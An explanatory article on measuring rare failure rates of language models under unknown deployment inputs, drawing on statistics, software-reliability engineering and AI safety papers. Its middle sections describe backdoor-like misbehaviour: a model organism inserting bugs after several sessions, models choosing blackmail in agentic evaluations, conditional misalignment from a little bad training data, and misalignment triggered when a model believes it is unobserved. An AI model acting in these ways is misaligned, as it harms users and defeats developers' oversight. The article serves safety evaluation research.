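# Rare AI failures and the problem of unknown deployment inputs

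## What does a failure rate measure?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. Increasingly, they also edit files, run programs and browse the web on a user's behalf. Before releasing a model, a developer runs it on a set of test inputs and counts how often it does something it should not, such as explaining how to make a poison or deleting data without permission. The failures that remain after this process tend to be rare and to depend on the input, and no developer can list in advance the inputs that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that an evaluation set typically holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A behaviour that never appeared in testing can therefore appear many times after release, even if the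 test inputs perfectly resembled the real ones. Test inputs usually differ from real ones, in which case the measured rate may describe conditions that few users are in.

### Inputs, failures and weights

An input, written x, is everything the model receives before it responds. This includes the user's message, the earlier conversation, the developer's standing instructions, and any files, search results or notes that come from the scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A narrower definition can lead testers to miss failures. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment by the company that makes Claude, describes an exercise with a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that auditors can practise on it. This model inserted bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with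 the same external memory file. A tester who counted only the latest message as the input, and began each trial with a fresh memory, could send it coding requests indefinitely without seeing it misbehave.

A failure rate also depends on how the failure is defined. For instructions on making chlorine gas, Jones and colleagues used several proxies, including the probability of one particular harmful sentence and the probability of a telltale keyword within that sentence. The keyword probability is higher for the same model and query. Failures that are a matter of judgement are even harder to define. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), pairs of clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether the model's replies to distressed users were acceptable.

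Given both definitions, f(x) is the probability that the model fails on input x. It is a probability rather than a yes or no because language models normally sample their outputs at random and can answer the same query differently each time. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability. They found many queries for which it was above zero but below 1%, including jailbreaks (prompts that people write to get around a model's refusals) that looked ineffective until someone tried them many times.

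The remaining ingredient is the input distribution P, which gives each possible input a probability P(x): how often it occurs in some body of testing or use. The failure rate is then

r(P) = Σₓ P(x) f(x)

or, in words, the average of the failure probabilities, weighted by how often each input comes up. The idea is older than language models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use the same formula for image classifiers and call P the "operational profile", a term that software engineers were already using in the early 1990s for a description of how people will operate a program.

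Suppose an assistant receives only two kinds of input, with these invented figures:

| Kind of input | Failure probability f(x) | Share of test inputs | Share of inputs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat question | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 80% |
| Agent task that runs into an access restriction | 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 20% |

Under the test distribution, the failure rate is 0.9999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.01, or about 2 in a million. Under the deployment distribution, the one the model meets in real use, it is 0.8 × 0.000001 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 2 in a thousand. The second rate is a thousand times the first, although the model is the same. If the testers had included no blocked tasks, the second term in their sum would have been zero, and their rate would have carried no information about failures on those tasks.

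In real cases, weighting inputs by how often they occur usually has a milder effect on the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on points in a square, divided the square into 250 × 250 cells and estimated the error probability in each. The average was 0.0030 with all cells weighted equally and 0.0049 with each cell weighted by how often inputs fell there, because both the errors and the inputs clustered near the boundary between the classes. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the weighting instead lowered the average from 0.107 to 0.037, though for images the team had to use a rougher version of the method that examined only the most frequent cells.

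OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a deployed chatbot's failure rates on test sets that the company built from cases its existing models handled badly. On the mental-health set, the August 2025 version of the model produced disallowed output in about 73% of cases and the October version in about 7%. OpenAI warns that these rates do not represent average traffic, so they are not the chance that a given user gets a bad answer. The improvement also differed between the test set and real traffic. Failures fell by roughly 90% on the test set, but OpenAI estimates that they fell by 65% in challenging mental-health conversations in real traffic. Some of that gap may come from grading, since the traffic estimate counts any response that falls short of the desired behaviour.

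### Messages, conversations, tasks and users

A rate also needs a unit of exposure, which defines what counts as one draw from P. The choice of unit can change the rate several times over. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a sevenfold difference. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages, a fivefold difference. These are not failure rates, because they measure signs in what users wrote regardless of how the model replied, but the unit affects failure rates in the same way. OpenAI's suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, don't isolate the effect of the unit because they count different events. The user figure counts explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also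 includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

At such low frequencies, the measured rate also depends on the detector's accuracy. If one message in 10,000 shows the signs, and a classifier is right 99% of the time on messages with and without them, then out of a million messages it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags about 10,000. OpenAI compares this problem to screening for rare diseases and cautions that small changes in measurement can materially change its estimates.

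To get from one unit to a larger one, Jones and colleagues use what they call aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure when the model answers n inputs once each:

1 − (1 − f(x₁)) (1 − f(x₂)) … (1 − f(xₙ))

A developer could truthfully publish several different failure rates for the same model. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on any given message. About one in 5,000 conversations of 20 messages will then contain a failure. A person who sends 1,000 messages a year has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure that year, and a service that handles a million messages a day will have at least one practically every day.

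Multiplying the probabilities for each input is valid if, once the inputs are fixed, one failure does not make the next more likely. In a conversation, the inputs are not fixed beforehand because each reply becomes part of the next input, and a model that has gone wrong once may well stay wrong. Suppose 1% of messages fail and every conversation has ten messages. If failures are independent, about 9.6% of conversations contain at least one, but if they occur only in conversations where every message fails, the figure is 1%. Converting a message failure rate into a conversation failure rate therefore requires some knowledge of how failures cluster. For agents, the natural unit is arguably the whole task, which can involve hundreds of calls to the model, any one of which might result in a serious error such as deleting the wrong database.

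### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

Two models can have the same failure rate r(P) but fail in different ways. One might fail with probability 1 in 10,000 on every input, while another always fails on one in 10,000 of the inputs drawn from P and never on the rest. Rerunning a single ordinary prompt enough times will eventually reveal the first model's failure but never the second's. The second model will fail often for a user whose inputs commonly contain its trigger, the input feature that causes the failure.

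In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to a limited set of customers, Anthropic drew a related distinction between coherent and context-dependent misalignment. Misalignment here covers actions that break the company's written principles for the model or are plainly undesirable, but not honest mistakes. In coherent misalignment, the assistant is well described as one broadly consistent misaligned agent, and misaligned computation helps cause most of what it does, though it may hide this. In context-dependent misalignment, the assistant is better described as a collection of sub-agents that different circumstances bring out, at least one of them misaligned. The bad behaviour may appear only on narrow and rare inputs, and on other inputs the assistant is actually safe rather than pretending to be. Anthropic treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with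 the context-dependent extreme being a model that misbehaves on a single prompt, and only some of the time.

Anthropic expects the coherent kind to be more dangerous, mainly because a disposition that is active nearly everywhere is more likely to be active when a good opportunity for harm arises, and because many small harmful actions can add up. The coherent kind is also easier to find, since an auditor who tries thousands of adversarial scenarios has a fair chance of finding a disposition that covers much of the input space but may never find one that covers a tiny part of it. Anthropic therefore relies relatively more on monitored use of the model by its own staff to find the narrow kind. However, misalignment that never surfaced in training may be blatant when it does surface, because training put no pressure on it to look innocent.

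Anthropic suggests a rough measure of coherence: the fraction of the input space that would elicit misaligned computation, as judged by someone with perfect insight into the model's workings. This fraction depends on how inputs are weighted, which the document doesn't specify. Weighting every possible text equally works badly because almost all possible texts are gibberish. Language models read text as tokens, which are pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 99.998% of all sequences up to a given length have exactly the maximum length, and almost all of those are meaningless. A model that misbehaved on every real programming task would therefore score practically zero. If inputs are weighted by actual traffic, the measure is again r(P), with misaligned computation as the failure event, and it changes whenever the traffic does. Weighting by how much damage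 an action could do would give yet another number. Anthropic isn't making an error here, since it calls the measure a heuristic and doesn't try to calculate it, but "narrow" and "rare" have no fixed meaning until someone specifies the distribution.

Anthropic revised its terms in August 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the new definition of misalignment, as a property of a specific computation in a given context, and paraphrases the rest. Coherence now concerns whether the model pursues some consistent goal. Pervasive misalignment occurs over a broad range of inputs, so it should show up during training or evaluation, while context-dependent misalignment occurs under conditions narrow enough that the developer could plausibly have missed them. This distinction in effect weights inputs by whatever the developer happened to sample. Mowshowitz objects that the context might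 be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Misalignment of that kind would be almost invisible in tests but could cover a large part of real use.

### Dispositions that nobody planted

A model can acquire a narrow disposition without anyone deliberately putting it there. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. They then post-train it, using a smaller set of examples and rewards to shape it into an assistant. Post-training lowers f(x) on the inputs it samples and, with luck, on similar inputs. On other inputs, tendencies from pretraining may survive. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives three reasons to expect that some will: pretraining accounts for most of the computing and data behind a modern model, early tendencies may be hard to overwrite, and the pretraining text includes a great deal about AI systems that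 scheme and deceive, in both fiction and technical papers on AI safety.

Anthropic's researchers put models into invented scenarios that closed off every ethical route to an assigned goal, and the models consistently took a harmful one, such as blackmail. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use, in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. On its Alignment Science blog, it later considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from another part of training. It concluded that a gap in the training data was largely to blame. The vast majority of the data used to teach the Claude 4 models good conduct was ordinary chat, which included no examples of a model using tools as an agent. Anthropic believes the models therefore fell back on what they had learned in pretraining when they faced the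 agent scenarios.

The Next Web (2026) reported that the company then wrote training stories in which fictional AI characters in similar predicaments behave well and explain why, and that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on that evaluation. This failure rate applies to the evaluation's scenarios, which the new stories resemble. It doesn't measure how often the models fail in other scenarios.

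Post-training can also create a narrow disposition. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Owain Evans and co-workers studied models trained on a little bad data mixed into a lot of harmless data. Even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mix, the models gave misaligned answers if a prompt asked for the reply as a Python string, a format that resembles the bad code. The researchers had chosen the bad data but had not designed this trigger. Since real post-training also tends to mix some flawed data with much good data, they expect that ordinary models could show no problems on standard evaluations and still have a similar disposition. Anthropic sees no reason to expect such dispositions to be strategic or well hidden. Its main worry is that the rare context that triggers the behaviour may happen to be one where the behaviour can do serious damage, which it thinks is unlikely but possible.

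### Four kinds of statement about residual risk

Developers and auditors make four kinds of statement about residual risk, the risk that remains after testing and repair.

- A measured rate is an estimate of r(P) for a stated distribution, with confidence limits that depend on how many inputs the testers drew.
- A search result records that people or programs went looking for failures with a certain amount of effort and did or did not find any, which is no rate at all, since the failures they find may be ones that users would hardly ever meet, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, point out.
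- A worst-case bound is a guarantee about f(x) for every input in a stated set, however likely or unlikely each one is, so that P drops out of the matter as long as the inputs stay within the set.
- Evidence from internals comes from a model's weights and from the activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, which Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to turn up in random sampling.

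## How much testing does a rare-failure claim need?

Suppose for now that test inputs are drawn at random from the same distribution as deployment inputs.

### The rule of three

Let p be the failure rate r(P), the chance that one randomly drawn input leads to a failure. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how high p could be before such a clean run would have been surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the borderline value solves

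(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, 3/n is an upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate after n tests with no failures. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure among the n tests raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it.

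| Clean tests | 95% limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a billion inputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

The last row amounts to three days of the service's entire traffic. Ruling out more than one expected failure a year would take three years' worth. For a service of any size, ruling out more than one expected failure over a given period takes about three times as many tests without a failure as there will be uses in that period.

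Published claims concern failure rates well up the table. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI preregistered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or higher, their threshold for a detectable incidence. A behaviour just below that threshold could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion responses.

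Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than bounding it, because the tester has to wait for failures and count them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of the rate requires about 10 million samples, enough for roughly 100 failures. Bounding the rate at 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 tests with no failures. Both figures assume a perfect grader. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the upper limit on the rate after n tests with no detected failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

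### Tests that repeat one another

The n in (1 − p)ⁿ counts independent draws. Suppose a million tests consist of 1,000 prompts run 1,000 times each, and the model either always fails on a given prompt or never does. The reruns then add no information, because the tester has sampled the input distribution only 1,000 times. The upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000, which at a billion inputs a day allows 3 million failures a day instead of 3,000. If every prompt had the same small chance of failure on each run, reruns would be as informative as new prompts.

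Kim and colleagues found failures close to the first case. They varied the names and numbers in templates for school arithmetic problems to make roughly 100,000 versions of each. On a problem about juggling, versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue accounted for about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. A tester who changed the juggler's name a million times but never used that fraction would have missed most of the failures. The scoring partly produced this pattern, because the team took a majority vote over repeated answers, which filters out one-off errors.

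Refusals of harmful requests are different, because rerunning or rewording a request can reveal failures that a single try misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 such requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When the model gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the team estimated that another small model, Phi-4, would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries. For the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases of that question, the estimate was 19%.

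Whether two prompts are near-duplicates depends on the features that cause the failure, which the tester usually doesn't know. Changing a name in the juggling problem may add almost nothing, while rephrasing a harmful request can amount to a new test. For failures that depend entirely on the prompt, the number of prompts is therefore at best an upper limit on the effective n.

### Flight software and self-driving cars

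Safety engineers did this arithmetic decades before language models. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) gives a systematic method for determining a system's operational profile and allocating development effort accordingly. An accurate profile would let testers match the test distribution to the deployment distribution, as assumed here. Two other 1993 papers explain why this match is not enough when the tolerable failure rate is extremely low.

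Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a control system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, the mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the failure probability per input has to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If a system only just met this standard, one copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, over a million years, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

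The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli also could not support the claim by extrapolating from successful debugging. In one program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. But they noted that testing would take only about 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input. Language models share part of this advantage because a developer can test thousands of copies at once, but the developer can also deploy thousands of copies to users.

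Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a Bayesian route, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

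The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, this observer must first see a billion hours without failure. Reliability this high is a reasonable requirement for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini note that with one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one failure.

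An observer with strong prior beliefs needs less testing, but the claim then rests mostly on those beliefs. In one of their examples, someone who requires a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing begins. They looked for grounds for such a belief in the development method, the record of similar products and formal proofs, and concluded that none could support it for complex software at the time. Fixing a fault can also introduce a new one, and engineers can gain confidence that it hasn't only by running the repaired software for a long time. A developer who retrains a model after a failure faces the same problem, because the earlier clean tests were run on a different model.

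*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Injuries were more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to show that self-driving cars did no worse on injuries.

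*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would develop a vehicle without many other precautions, so the author and colleagues prefer to ask how much the driving adds to prior confidence. That fairly describes how companies work, but it leaves open Littlewood and Strigini's question of whether the companies' prior confidence is justified.

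### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A pass-or-fail test records whether a language model failed on a query, but not how likely it was to fail. Jones and colleagues measure that likelihood, the elicitation probability f(x), which may be one in a million on a query that passes every ordinary test. They then study how the highest values grow as they draw more queries. A thousand queries will include about one from the riskiest 0.1%, and 100,000 will include about one from the riskiest 0.001%. If the highest values rise regularly, a small sample might be enough to predict those in a larger one.

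They first convert each probability into a score:

ψ(x) = −ln(−ln f(x))

Higher probabilities give higher scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, for which

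ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

at high scores. They fit this straight line to the ten highest-scoring queries in the test set. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the riskiest 1% of queries each have a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. Going from the worst of 100 queries to the worst of 1,000 shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then fail about 1.7% of the time, compared with once in 10,000 runs for the worst of 1,000.

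In the main experiments, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The researchers based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared it with results on a much larger set drawn from the rest. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test set instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

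| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 1.7 (50 times) | 2.4 (250 times) |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 (6 times) | 3.7 (4,500 times) |
| Chance of at least one failure, one run per query | 1.3 (20 times) | 2.5 (330 times) |

A forecast that is typically wrong by a factor of 50 is a rough guide, although in many of the misses for the highest probability, both the forecast and the actual value were tiny. The direction of the error matters more to a developer deciding whether to release a model. The line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

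Most of these results use the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model's developer can calculate without generating any text. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole answers and checked them for useful instructions. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the time the method correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed on more than half of attempts. The team also wrote 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions for an application) and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned option more likely than the alternative, forecasts of its highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the bell curve's 0.18.

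The deployments in these experiments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the test sets. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the fitted line by six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think it would extend that far, but checking would take more queries than anyone could practically generate. The method also requires the model to show some tendency toward the failure on the sampled queries. If a specific trigger appears in one query in ten million and always makes the model fail, and the model has no tendency to fail that way elsewhere, a line fitted to the ten riskiest of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not reflect that failure.

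The method's most important assumption is that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta test, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and users use models in new settings. Bounds that allow for these changes require different mathematics.

### Cheaper estimates in 2026

Estimating f(x) when it is tiny takes the most computation, and several groups have since reduced the amount needed. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight those answers to correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer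 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

The team then used its estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. However, the 7,725 requests were 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals. The description suggests that the random split put paraphrases of the same original in both groups. If so, the "unseen" requests were similar to requests in the 30%, and the result is weaker evidence about requests on new subjects.

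Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to the inputs. Their program learns which values in a template tend to cause errors, tests those more often and reweights the results. In the best case, this cut the number of model runs by a factor of 156. Among models with over 99.9% accuracy, the estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. However, the program has to find some failures before it can learn from them, and the team left out combinations of model and template where failures were too rare. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They use its internal activations to judge which partial answers look likely to end in the rare event, and repeatedly shift sampling effort to those.

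In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate small probabilities as products of larger ones, using only a model's answers. They keep the worst fraction of a set of prompts, generate variants that are at least as bad, keep the worst fraction of those, and so on, then multiply the fractions together. If they keep a tenth each time, six steps reach one in a million. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model gives extremely long answers. The prompts come from a formula that strings together tokens from a second model's vocabulary, and changing the second model substantially changed the estimated probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

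## What happens to a failure rate when the inputs change?

The simplest way to forecast the number of failures in deployment is to multiply the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this with failure rates measured on 90 prompts. The forecast is right only if deployment queries cause failures as often as those prompts do. How far the deployment failure rate, r(Q), can be from the test failure rate, r(P), depends on how the deployment distribution Q differs from the test distribution P.

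The bounds in this section assume that f(x), the probability of failure on input x, is the same in testing and in use. Since x includes everything the model receives, this is nearly true by definition if the developer deploys the same model with the same settings. But small changes in settings can change f(x). *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the randomness of sampling and the numerical precision of the weights in eight small language models. Evaluations that kept these settings fixed substantially overstated how reliable the models would be in deployment on the same tasks.

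### Tested and untested inputs

Let e be the share of deployment inputs that could not have come up in testing, meaning that P(x) is zero. Among the rest, let M be the largest value of Q(x)/P(x), the ratio of an input's frequency in deployment to its frequency in testing.

For every input that could have come up in testing, Q(x) is at most M·P(x), so together these inputs contribute at most M·r(P) to the failure rate in use. For the others, the tests give no information about f(x), which could be as high as 1, so they contribute at most e. Therefore

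r(Q) ≤ M · r(P) + e

Suppose a million tests without a failure have put the upper limit on r(P) at 3 in a million. No input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, and 0.1% of deployment inputs could not have come up in testing. Then

r(Q) ≤ 10 × 0.000003 + 0.001 = 0.00103

The untested 0.1% accounts for 97% of this limit. Running ten million clean tests instead of one million would lower the limit only to 0.001003. The untested inputs may well be harmless, but more testing on P can't show that.

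In the earlier invented example, agent tasks that ran into an access restriction made up 0.01% of test inputs and 20% of deployment inputs, so M is 2,000. The bound is 4 in a thousand, twice the true rate. If the testers had left out blocked tasks, e and the bound would both be 20%.

For ordinary test sets, M is probably much larger than 10. The same inequality applies to any event, including a classifier labelling a transcript as real use, so a classifier that can tell tests from real use puts a lower limit on M. Williams and colleagues had a model label transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 94.6% of production conversations as real use, but at most 1.1% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations. M must therefore be at least 0.946/0.011, or about 86, unless many production inputs could not have come up in testing at all.

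*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) gives a general reason to expect large ratios. It studies comparisons between people who did and didn't receive a treatment. The more characteristics researchers record, the better they can predict which group a person is in. A cap on the frequency ratio also limits the total information that distinguishes the groups, so when there are many characteristics, each can add only a tiny amount on average. A prompt with thousands of tokens has many characteristics. However, a tester who knew which features determine failure would only need to compare how often those features occur, and the largest ratio for them could be much smaller.

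### Two measures of distance

The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. Since failure is an event,

r(Q) ≤ r(P) + TV(P, Q)

This bound covers untested inputs and doesn't require a cap on the ratio. But if 0.1% of traffic moves from one kind of input to another, the distance is 0.001, so the bound on r(Q) is at least 0.001 no matter how low r(P) is.

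The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the frequency ratio over deployment inputs:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₓ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

Its unit is the nat, and it is infinite if any deployment input has zero probability in testing. Recording only whether each input led to a failure discards information, so it cannot increase the divergence. *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (2023) derives this inequality for an arbitrary event. With p for r(P) and q for r(Q), it reads

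q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(Q‖P)

If p is 1 in a million and the divergence is 0.01 nats, the failure rate can rise to about 1.6 in a thousand. At q = 0.00157, the first term is 0.00157 × ln 1,570, or about 0.0116, and the second is about −0.0016, so the left side is about 0.01. The failure rate rises this much if every failing input becomes 1,570 times as common and every other input becomes 0.16% less common.

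| Divergence (nats) | Highest possible rate, starting from 1 in a million | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion inputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000004 | 2 in a million | 2,000 |
| 0.000014 | 10 in a million | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 230 in a million | 230,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,600 in a million | 1,600,000 |

A small divergence allows such large increases because it limits only an average, which a few enormous ratios on rare inputs hardly affect. For tighter control of rare events, Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, use Rényi divergences, a family of measures that give more weight to large ratios. One member of the family leads to the bound

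r(Q) ≤ √(r(P) · W)

where W is the average squared ratio over test inputs. In the blocked-task example, W is about 400 and the limit is 2.8%, looser than the 0.4% from M. At the far end of the family is the largest ratio itself, which gives the M bound again. Birrell and colleagues consider a cap on the ratio untenable in many cases, because it requires rare values to die away at least as fast under the true distribution as under the one the analyst assumed.

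### Reweighting old test results

A tester who knows Q can correct the failure rate instead of only bounding it. Importance weighting multiplies each test result by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) before averaging:

estimate of r(Q) = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it passed. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, used these weights to fit statistical models. He also introduced the term covariate shift, for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and outcomes the same.

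A million tests in the blocked-task example would include about 100 blocked tasks, each with a weight of 2,000, and 999,900 chat questions, each with a weight of about 0.8. On average, one blocked task fails and adds 2,000/1,000,000, or 0.002, to the estimate, so the estimate is correct on average. But there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 fails, in which case the estimate will be around 1 in a million or zero. If two fail, the estimate will be twice the true rate.

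Statisticians often describe this loss of precision with an effective sample size:

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For the million tests, this is about 2,500. It is only a heuristic, and it can mislead when failures are rare. If no test fails, putting 2,500 into the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.12%, below the true rate of 0.2%. Yet this would happen about 13% of the time, far more than the 5% that a 95% limit allows. Treating the blocked tasks separately is safer. After a hundred runs without a failure, their failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and since they make up 20% of use, they could add as much as 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate.

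*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that reweighting needs roughly e^KL(Q‖P) tests to estimate an ordinary average, provided that the logarithm of the ratio doesn't vary too much. For a rare event A, the paper replaces Q with the distribution of only the cases where A occurs. The required number of tests is then at least 1/P(A), or 1/r(P) for failures. Reweighting therefore cannot make up for failures that were too rare to appear in the tests.

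Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that a common check, estimating the variance from the weighted sample, can pass when the estimate is badly wrong. They propose checking instead whether one weight makes up a large share of the total, but give a counterexample. The test inputs are spread evenly over N possibilities, while the target distribution puts slightly more than half its probability on one of them. Until that input is sampled, all the observed weights are equal and the check passes. A trigger that is rare in testing but common in use could produce the same result.

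If the trigger, a blocked task, never appeared in testing, the weighted estimate would settle at 0.8 in a million and look more precise the longer testing went on. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) points out that guarantees based on importance weighting typically become vacuous in this situation.

Testers must also estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs and converting its confidence into a ratio. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) calls it infeasible to estimate the distribution of prompts directly, and instead compares prompts by their sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) weights results by a profile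 of each input. It assumes that every deployment profile occurs in testing and that results within a profile follow the same distribution in both. The second assumption is risky for rare failures because two prompts can have the same profile when only one contains the trigger, and the trigger may become more common while the profile's frequency stays the same.

### Evaluating over a set of possible distributions

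When Q is unknown, an evaluator can define a set of candidate distributions for Q and report the highest failure rate among them. This is called distributionally robust evaluation. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) applies it to a fixed model and a fixed test set, with medical diagnosis as its example.

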